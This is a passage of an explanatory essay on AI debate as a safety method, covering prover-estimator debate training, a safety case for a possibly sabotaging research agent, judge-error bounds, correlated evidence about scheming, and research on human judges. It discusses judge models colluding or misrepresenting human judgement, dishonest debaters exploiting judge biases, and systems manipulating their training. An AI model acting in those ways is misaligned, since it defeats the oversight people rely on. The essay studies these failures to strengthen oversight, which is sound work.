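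The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not clearly do better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can learn. Their measurements point to uninformative play more than to debaters exploiting the estimator's weaknesses. The prover hardly behaved differently from the untrained model, so it can't have learned much of an exploitative strategy. Their models were small and their debates shallow, as they acknowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence about what stronger models could learn.

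It does illustrate how much training depends on the leaf judge. Muddled subclaims made the rulings noisier, so the estimator got poor feedback and the prover had little to learn from. Guan and Hou recommend first testing the leaf judge on claims that a program can check, and training only once its rulings are stable.

### Two bounds on judge error

Buhl and colleagues chose prover-estimator debate as the example protocol for their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent works only on conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgements and expect people to have less systematic bias on the remaining questions.

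They say that random errors "should wash out over the course of training". But these errors still shrink the reward for honesty. If a ruling is wrong with probability e, detecting the remaining difference in reward between honesty and dishonesty takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many debates as it would without errors. That is about 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, and 25 times at 40%.

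The safety case needs two bounds on systematic error. Claim C5.1 is that the human input's systematic error relative to reality is bounded, and claim C5.2 is that the judge model's systematic error relative to that human input is bounded. If both bounds hold on the induced distribution, the judge model's error rate relative to reality is at most their sum, however the errors overlap.

The two claims need different evidence. For C5.1, developers could run trial debates in subjects such as mathematics and compare people's rulings with known answers, though the results might not carry over to other subjects. When the answers are unknown, they can look for familiar biases but may miss others. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how low the error needs to be.

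For C5.2, their main worry is that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. A high rate of agreement in tests would then prove little. They suggest testing whether the judge model could deceive in this way, but are unsure that an argument based on such tests would work for very capable models.

### Blocked claims and unanswered questions

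Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block types of claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. Bob might block any claim that a function is safe because of its name, so that Alice would have to argue from the code and the judge would never have to assess the misleading claim. But this works only if a debater recognises the bias and has a reason to block the claims it affects, and a dishonest debater could try to block claims that would expose it. If Alice can reach a true conclusion only through a blocked type of claim, the debate can't establish that conclusion.

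Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on Alice's payoff averaged over many questions, but they do not prove that the judge can always tell which debater is right. Their result is therefore weaker than their description of prover-estimator debate as returning no answer to unstable queries, which would make it safe for every query but useful only for stable ones. Developers can tell from a low average that training has failed on a set of questions, but not which of those questions to leave unanswered. To decline individual questions, they would need another test of stability.

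Declining to answer has drawbacks even if such a test exists. A protocol that answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 1% of those wrong gives 2 wrong answers and 198 right ones. One that answers all 1,000 and gets 5% wrong gives 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones. The second may be better for routine research tasks, but the first is probably better for deciding whether to release a dangerous system, provided that the company treats the 800 unanswered questions as open. If the company instead relies on the AI system's unchecked answers to those questions, it brings back the errors that the protocol avoided by declining.

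The safety case makes a similar trade-off when the agent produces a research paper. The company uses the paper only if it passes all of n debates. If each debate independently rejects a sound paper 5% of the time, ten debates reject 40% of sound papers. If a false paper has an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, it would pass all ten about once in ten million attempts. But if the agent exploits a bias that every judge shares, a false paper could pass all ten debates as easily as one.

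The protocol would probably decline long chains of reasoning most often. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can check, and keeping prover-estimator debate for less precise claims. Some questions may fit neither method. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case, gives the example of whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau finds it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

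### Correct answers and correlated evidence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use independent evidence to make fragile arguments stable. Alice supports each claim with several pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote among them. The vote helps little if the pieces share a flaw.

The protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a lack of stability makes their protocol less useful but not less safe, except for arguments that rely on this kind of voting, where safety also requires independence. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* tries to formalise the problem, but its author does not work on debate and had not had the argument checked by anyone who does.

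*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that correlated evidence can produce an overconfident conclusion even when every individual finding is correct, up to its stated uncertainty. Its example is ten research papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective), but that all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave.

In an invented example, the chance that the system is scheming starts at 50%, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way and the chance of scheming is still 50%. The overall chance is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. A judge could rule correctly on what each paper found and how strong its evidence would be if the theory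 held, and the company would still badly underestimate the danger.

An opponent who knew about the shared theory could make it a separate subclaim. Some connections are harder to spot, because any two papers may look unrelated even when a larger group depends on a common assumption. The connections can also change suddenly. For instance, if a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not do so fails at once. A company could rely on a few key papers to keep the connections simple, but it would then have to trust whoever selected them, possibly an AI agent.

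Most debate protocols combine subclaims by a deductive rule, which doesn't account for such connections. Prover-estimator debate does better within a single split, because Bob can say that several subclaims are likely to fail together. But the judge rules on only one leaf, so the ruling never directly tests what Bob said about the combination.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. It also proposes having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check more easily. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. If a debate relies on the judge to decide this, a wrong answer could undermine every vote that counts those pieces separately.

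## The call for social scientists to study judges, and what it concedes

Whether people can judge debates well enough is a question about human reasoning, but most AI safety researchers specialise in machine learning. In February 2019, Geoffrey Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, appealed for help from other fields in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. The article proposes testing debate on human participants without waiting for better AI systems. It also explains what must be true of people for debate to work, and why this would be hard to establish.

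### Experiments without any AI

Irving and Askell hypothesise that optimal play in a debate, meaning play that convinces the judge as well as possible, leads to true and useful answers. Some of the questions they have in mind are about values, where "true" needs a definition. They suggest that the right answer is the one a person would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think and no biases, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They warn that this definition may not work for real people, whose moral judgements mix reasoning with intuition and emotion.

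AI systems could not yet debate in natural language in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. Designers of computer interfaces already used a similar technique, in which a hidden person plays the machine. The experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge.

Suitable tasks are hard to find. The researchers must know the right answer to score the judge, but the judge must not know it, and a false answer has to be plausible. The debaters need to know more than the judge, or the judge wouldn't need them. A complete proof should be too long for one debater to write out, because the experiment is meant to test whether debaters can narrow down a dispute. The judge also needs some facts to check, since a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless. Honest debaters shouldn't win because liars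 hesitate or sound nervous, since AI systems might not do so when they lie. Finally, the experiment needs enough questions and participants for a statistically reliable result.

The hidden science-fiction stories in later experiments meet most of these conditions, but they fall short of Irving and Askell's further ideal that the task resemble real uses of AI.

### The judge who picked the liar

Before publishing their call, Irving and Askell had tried a few debates informally. The simplest was based on a website that Irving and colleagues built for the 2018 paper. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about it. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw on a blank background, plus one pixel from each debater. In one example, the liar describes part of a dog's floppy ear as the pointed ear of a cat. The honest debater objects that there are bricks where the cat's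 head should be. The liar answers that the animal is behind the bricks, but then an edge should be visible where the bricks cover it. There is no such edge, and the liar resigns.

Honest players usually won, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result. People find it hard to invent details quickly, so a judge could expose the liar by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. But an AI system might lie fluently at any speed, so this test might not expose it.

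They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. One debate was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal, which roughly means whether random choices help computers solve more problems quickly. The debaters wrote the transcript with little input from the judge in the room, to avoid giving away who was lying. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake.

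In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The liar claimed that a quantum computer could quickly solve SAT, a well-known logic problem. This time every judge identified the liar, including several who only read the transcript, but the judge in the room admitted that a lot of the argument was too advanced for them. At one point, the honest debater was sure the liar's algorithm failed but could not say where without doing a long calculation. This difficulty resembles the obfuscated arguments later found at OpenAI. The answer treated as correct was only what both experts believed, because nobody had proved it.

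Irving and Askell offer this transcript as an illustration, not as data. Their main lesson from it was that the structure of a debate matters a great deal. The failed trial does not show that the judge couldn't follow the argument, since one sentence might have cleared up the misunderstanding. But it is a warning for recursive debate, where a judge who sees only a leaf claim can't ask what it means and the honest debater can't tell that the judge has misread it.

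### Seven questions and the search for superjudges

Irving and Askell ask social scientists seven questions. How well do people judge debates without selection or training? Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without an answer key? Do people who judge well in one subject also judge well in others? Can training or practice make people better judges? Which kinds of question do people answer reliably? Which restrictions on the debaters would make debates easier to judge? Do groups judge better than individuals?

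Several of these questions grew out of remedies that Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 for belief bias, such as majority votes, clearer instructions and extra weight for better judges. The psychology research they cited doesn't always support the obvious remedy. One study found that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias, so calm, factual debates may not be the easiest to judge.

Irving and Askell based their ideas for selecting and training judges on research into forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and kept doing so for years. These "superforecasters" owed much of their success to particular methods and habits of thought. They improved with practice and did better still in teams. Even brief training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' predictions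 one or two years later. Irving and Askell hope that researchers could likewise find, train or assemble "superjudges" and be confident that the debates they judged would favour the truth.

Forecasters have two advantages over debate judges. Events eventually show who was right, so Tetlock could score every forecaster on the questions that mattered. And nobody arranges world events to exploit a particular forecaster's weaknesses, whereas a trained debater looks for whatever its judge gets wrong. A superjudge who does well against ordinary debaters might therefore not do as well against trained ones.

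Finding enough superjudges is another difficulty. Irving and Askell can't rule out that training an advanced system would take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. If a company needed 10,000 superjudges and only one person in 50 qualified, it would have to test half a million people. It could instead train a judge model on a few superjudges' rulings, but would then have to accept the model's own mistakes.

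### The threshold hypothesis

The 2019 article reframes the threshold of judge performance that Irving and colleagues had inferred from the PSPACE theorem. It describes debate as an amplifier that improves the verdicts of judges who accept correction and worsens those of judges who cling to their biases. If this is right, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether people are above it. They call the model "only intuition" and add that the threshold might differ widely between questions.

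A small model shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose that Alice is honest and her claim is true. In each round she chooses between two sound arguments, and Bob then chooses between two replies. For each complete line of argument, the judge has a probability p of being someone who would rule for Alice, independently of the other lines, and both debaters can foresee the ruling. In a debate of one round, an argument is safe for Alice only if she would win after either reply, which has a probability of p². She can force a win if at least one of her two arguments is safe:

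f(p) = 1 − (1 − p²)²

Each further round applies the same formula to the previous result.

| Rounds | Alice can force a win if p = 70% | Alice can force a win if p = 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 51% |
| 3 | 86% | 38% |
| 5 | 98% | 13% |

The threshold is at about 62%, where f(p) = p. Longer debates help judges whose accuracy is above it and harm those below it, as Irving and Askell suspected. But the threshold depends on the choices available. If Bob has three replies in each round instead of two, it rises to about 85%. In the password example, Alice has only one honest way to divide her claim, so any accuracy below 100% is too low when debates grow long. Researchers would therefore have to ask whether people are above the threshold for particular rules and kinds of argument, rather than in general.

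Experiments so far do not show a clear threshold among people. If there were a simple threshold, debate should make weaker judges worse. But participants in Carro and colleagues' study started out worse than chance and still improved, and those who were less confident at first gained more. Rahman and colleagues found that debate helped both people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and sceptics. However, the hypothesis is about debaters who play optimally, and the debaters in these experiments had not been trained to exploit their judges.

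### What the call concedes

The first concession is that debate's guarantee depends on a fact about people. Irving and colleagues had already written that whether debate works "involves empirical questions about humans", and Irving and Askell say that developers who use debate to align an AI system need to know whether people are strong enough as judges. Bob's rejection rule, prover-estimator debate and judge models trained on human rulings each still depend on some claim about people that no theorem can establish.

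Honesty also has to win before human judges when the debaters are as skilled as possible. Irving and Askell stress that honesty might win in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters even if practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Human debaters are a poor substitute for trained AI systems because many dislike lying or have no practice at it. Experts may be good only at telling the truth about their subject. Even after training debaters extensively, researchers would not know whether a better strategy exists.

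This part of the concession has weakened since 2019, because AI systems can now debate in natural language. Researchers no longer have to rely on humans who are reluctant to lie, and can train debaters against the judges they are testing. They can also check whether judges become more accurate as debaters improve. Carro and colleagues note that when Khan and colleagues optimised their debaters for persuasiveness, the judges did better. If accuracy kept rising, that would be some reason to expect it to hold up against stronger debaters. But the trend can reverse when a debater finds a new trick, as Bob did with his longer critiques in DeepMind's early training runs, and no experiment can rule out a trick that no available debater has found.

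A successful lie is easier to interpret, because stronger liars could presumably repeat it. But it doesn't prove the judge is inadequate. A stronger honest debater might have exposed the lie, just as a more alert one could have corrected the judge in the debate about P and BPP.

Finally, Irving and Askell concede that nobody can measure whether a debate produced the right answer unless that answer is already known. But developers want to use debate on questions whose answers they don't know. Irving and Askell propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and moving gradually to harder and more value-laden ones, but at some point the experimenters will have no known answers to check the results against.

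There are partial ways around this dilemma. One of Irving and Askell's examples uses an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés under names that sounded either White or African American. The name alone changed how often employers replied. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the name should not affect who gets one.

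Researchers could test leaf rulings in the same way. They could show some judges routine 700 with its misleading function name, "secure write", and show others the same routine with a neutral name. If the rulings differ, at least some must be wrong, and researchers can tell this without knowing the correct ruling. The test can detect even a bias that nearly all judges share, provided the researchers suspect what triggers it, but it can't detect a mistake that judges make equally under both names.

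Researchers can also wait for the truth to emerge, or seek a slower and more careful answer, as Irving proposed for estimating ε. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* explains why waiting may not be safe. Scientists have often misjudged new ideas, and whole fields have rejected well-supported ones, but repeated testing usually corrected these errors over time. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI system before anyone discovers the mistake.

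Good test questions are scarce even where answers exist. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for safety-related questions with reliable answers that AI models still often got wrong. They reviewed more than forty sets of questions and used eight. They most often rejected a set because models had almost mastered it. A debate experiment can still use a rejected set of this kind if the judge doesn't know the answers. But it then tests debate on questions that AI systems can already answer, and developers will most need oversight on questions that those systems can't answer.

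With all these methods, developers still have to assume that people who judge checkable questions well will also judge uncheckable ones well. No experiment can test this directly. Researchers can only test whether good judgement carries over from one checkable subject to another, so Irving and Askell consider such generalisation necessary for trusting debate.

### Why the concession may be less damaging than it looks

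Every method that learns from people's answers depends on the quality of those answers. If raters score an AI system's work, their biases enter the training data without any opponent to point them out. Irving and Askell therefore intend most of their questions to apply well beyond debate. Researchers working on other forms of oversight take a similar view. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues say that the problems of combining human and AI judgement are fundamentally ones for fields such as psychology, cognitive science and education. The concession is therefore little reason for developers to prefer ordinary human ratings to debate, although it is a reason not to present the theorems as a guarantee.

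Stating a premise so that others can test it is also normal in engineering. Cryptographers rely on certain mathematical problems being hard, though they can't prove it, and they trust a system more the longer experts have failed to break it. Developers could treat debate judges the same way. But few people have tried hard to break these judges so far, and an attacker who succeeded in a real training run might not reveal it.

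Irving and Askell add that developers have more freedom than most social scientists. A psychologist usually wants to know how people behave in everyday life, but a developer only wants the best judgements it can get. The developer can therefore train its judges, change the rules and drop people who perform badly, as long as this doesn't introduce a new bias.

They also suggest that if people turn out to be poor judges of some questions, developers could prevent AI systems from answering those questions. Irving and Askell believe that delaying a decision is usually safe, since it leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI system. But developers must first know which questions people judge badly, and on topics without an answer key this runs into the same dilemma. Delay may also hurt a company whose competitors answer the question anyway.

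Another fallback is to compare protocols. A finding that one form of debate reliably beats another may hold for future AI systems even if the accuracy figures for the two forms don't. Such comparisons help developers choose a protocol, but they don't show whether the better one is safe. If dishonest debaters win 20% of the time under one set of rules and 10% under another, the second set is better but still far from safe.

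The best evidence is for the value of negative results. In OpenAI's human experiments, dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language and obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano responded to the ambiguity with cross-examination, and theorists later developed prover-estimator debate in response to the obfuscated arguments. People found both problems by playing the game, as Irving and Askell had hoped, and the debaters didn't have to be anywhere near optimal to reveal them.

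"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" argues that findings about judges would outlast particular training methods, since "the algorithms may change; humans will not." This is less reassuring now because judges who use AI systems every day may come to trust them more, or recognise patterns in their answers, even if people's basic reasoning abilities change slowly. Results from a 2019 experiment therefore might not apply to judges in 2026.

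### From an appeal to a research programme

Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs The Alignment Project. According to *bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, the project aims to recruit experts from relevant fields, and Irving gave the keynote at its conference in October 2025. One of its research agendas, AISI's *Cognitive Science* (2025), lists eight problems that it credits to the 2019 article. Some closely follow the original questions, such as whether groups and discussion improve human ratings. Others are more specific, such as whether raters should get more time per question if that means collecting fewer ratings, and whether people can judge an AI expert's reliability from its tone, as they sometimes can with human experts.

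AISI assumes that the quality of every output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can recognise it yet. This assumption gives researchers a clear definition of error, but it doesn't resolve the ground-truth dilemma, because they can't score an experiment against answers that are knowable only in theory.

The agenda also calls for more human trials of debate protocols. AISI points out that recent human experiments have not used cross-examination. Experiments with human debaters can only approximate cross-examination, because nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind, but researchers can do it with AI debaters and human judges. AISI also wants people to try prover-estimator debate, and to test whether small changes in what participants see cause large changes in the result.

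In May 2026, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, widened the argument to all human supervision of AI. Irving is one of the co-authors. They describe the cognitive and social side of human judgements as "strikingly under-examined", and name five bottlenecks:

- People's judgements are biased and depend on context.
- People hold different values and dispute them.
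- Their attention is limited, and so is the amount of work they can check.
- They have a limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise.
- They often lack the expertise to verify an answer.

Debate mainly addresses the last of these by narrowing a dispute to one claim, which saves attention. It may reduce bias if judges accept correction. It offers little help with disputed values, because the proofs assume that each leaf has one correct answer. If two groups of judges disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, neither is making an error that Bob could expose. In 2019, Irving and Askell mostly set such disagreements aside to focus on a single person's values.

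In a related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in the development of leading AI systems. They describe their workshop as "a call to arms" and want cognitive scientists to study what human feedback measures and how talking to AI systems changes people's values.

Some of the new work studies ways other than debate to help judges. Shi, Voudouris and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of questions and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%. Because they made different mistakes, a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been right on 78.0%.

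The researchers then gave other participants help from AI. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people who saw three possible answers, each with a short justification, were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people without help. A method that divided questions into smaller tasks had a similar effect with another model. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to these conditions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The justifications also came without rebuttals. Still, the result is a good reason to score debate separately on questions that the AI system gets wrong on its own, because an average over all questions can hide that people are correcting the AI's mistakes less often.

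### Which of the seven questions have had an experiment

Research on human judges has concentrated on the questions that a single experiment can answer.

| Question from 2019 | Published experiments on debate with human judges |
|---|---|
| How well do people judge by default? | Several, all on whole debates |
| Can researchers identify good judges? | Partial: confidence was a useful sign for Carro and colleagues but not for Liu and colleagues |
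| Does judging ability carry over between subjects? | Apparently none |
| Does training improve judges? | Apparently no comparison of trained and untrained judges |
| Which questions do people judge best? | Accuracy varies by topic, but nobody has systematically tested why |
| Which restrictions on debaters help? | Partial: OpenAI tried structured rounds, and Liu and colleagues measured four rhetorical techniques without testing a ban on them |
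| Do groups judge better? | One substantial set of experiments, by Carro and colleagues |

Carro and colleagues came close to testing whether skill at judging transfers to other subjects. After a debate about one aspect of a topic, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft, they asked participants about another aspect, such as a crash in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transferable benefit, but the increase could easily be due to chance. Even a real increase would show only that correcting a belief affects beliefs about related facts, not that participants had gained a skill at judging that works in both law and physics.

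They also could not have measured such a skill, because each participant judged only one debate, and a single verdict is very little evidence of how good a judge is. The same is true of the study by Liu and colleagues.

A direct test would have the same people judge many debates in two unrelated subjects, and check whether those who do well in one also do well in the other. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time on average, and their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 40 debates per subject, luck would affect the scores more than ability. Even if ability carried over perfectly, the correlation between the two scores would be only about 0.35. With 100 judges, that would be enough to show that some ability carries over, but not to identify individual superjudges reliably. With 200 debates per subject, the correlation would be about 0.73.

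At 15 minutes per debate, the smaller test would take each judge 20 hours and the larger one 100 hours. The smaller test is feasible, since the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment each spent about 16 hours on research.
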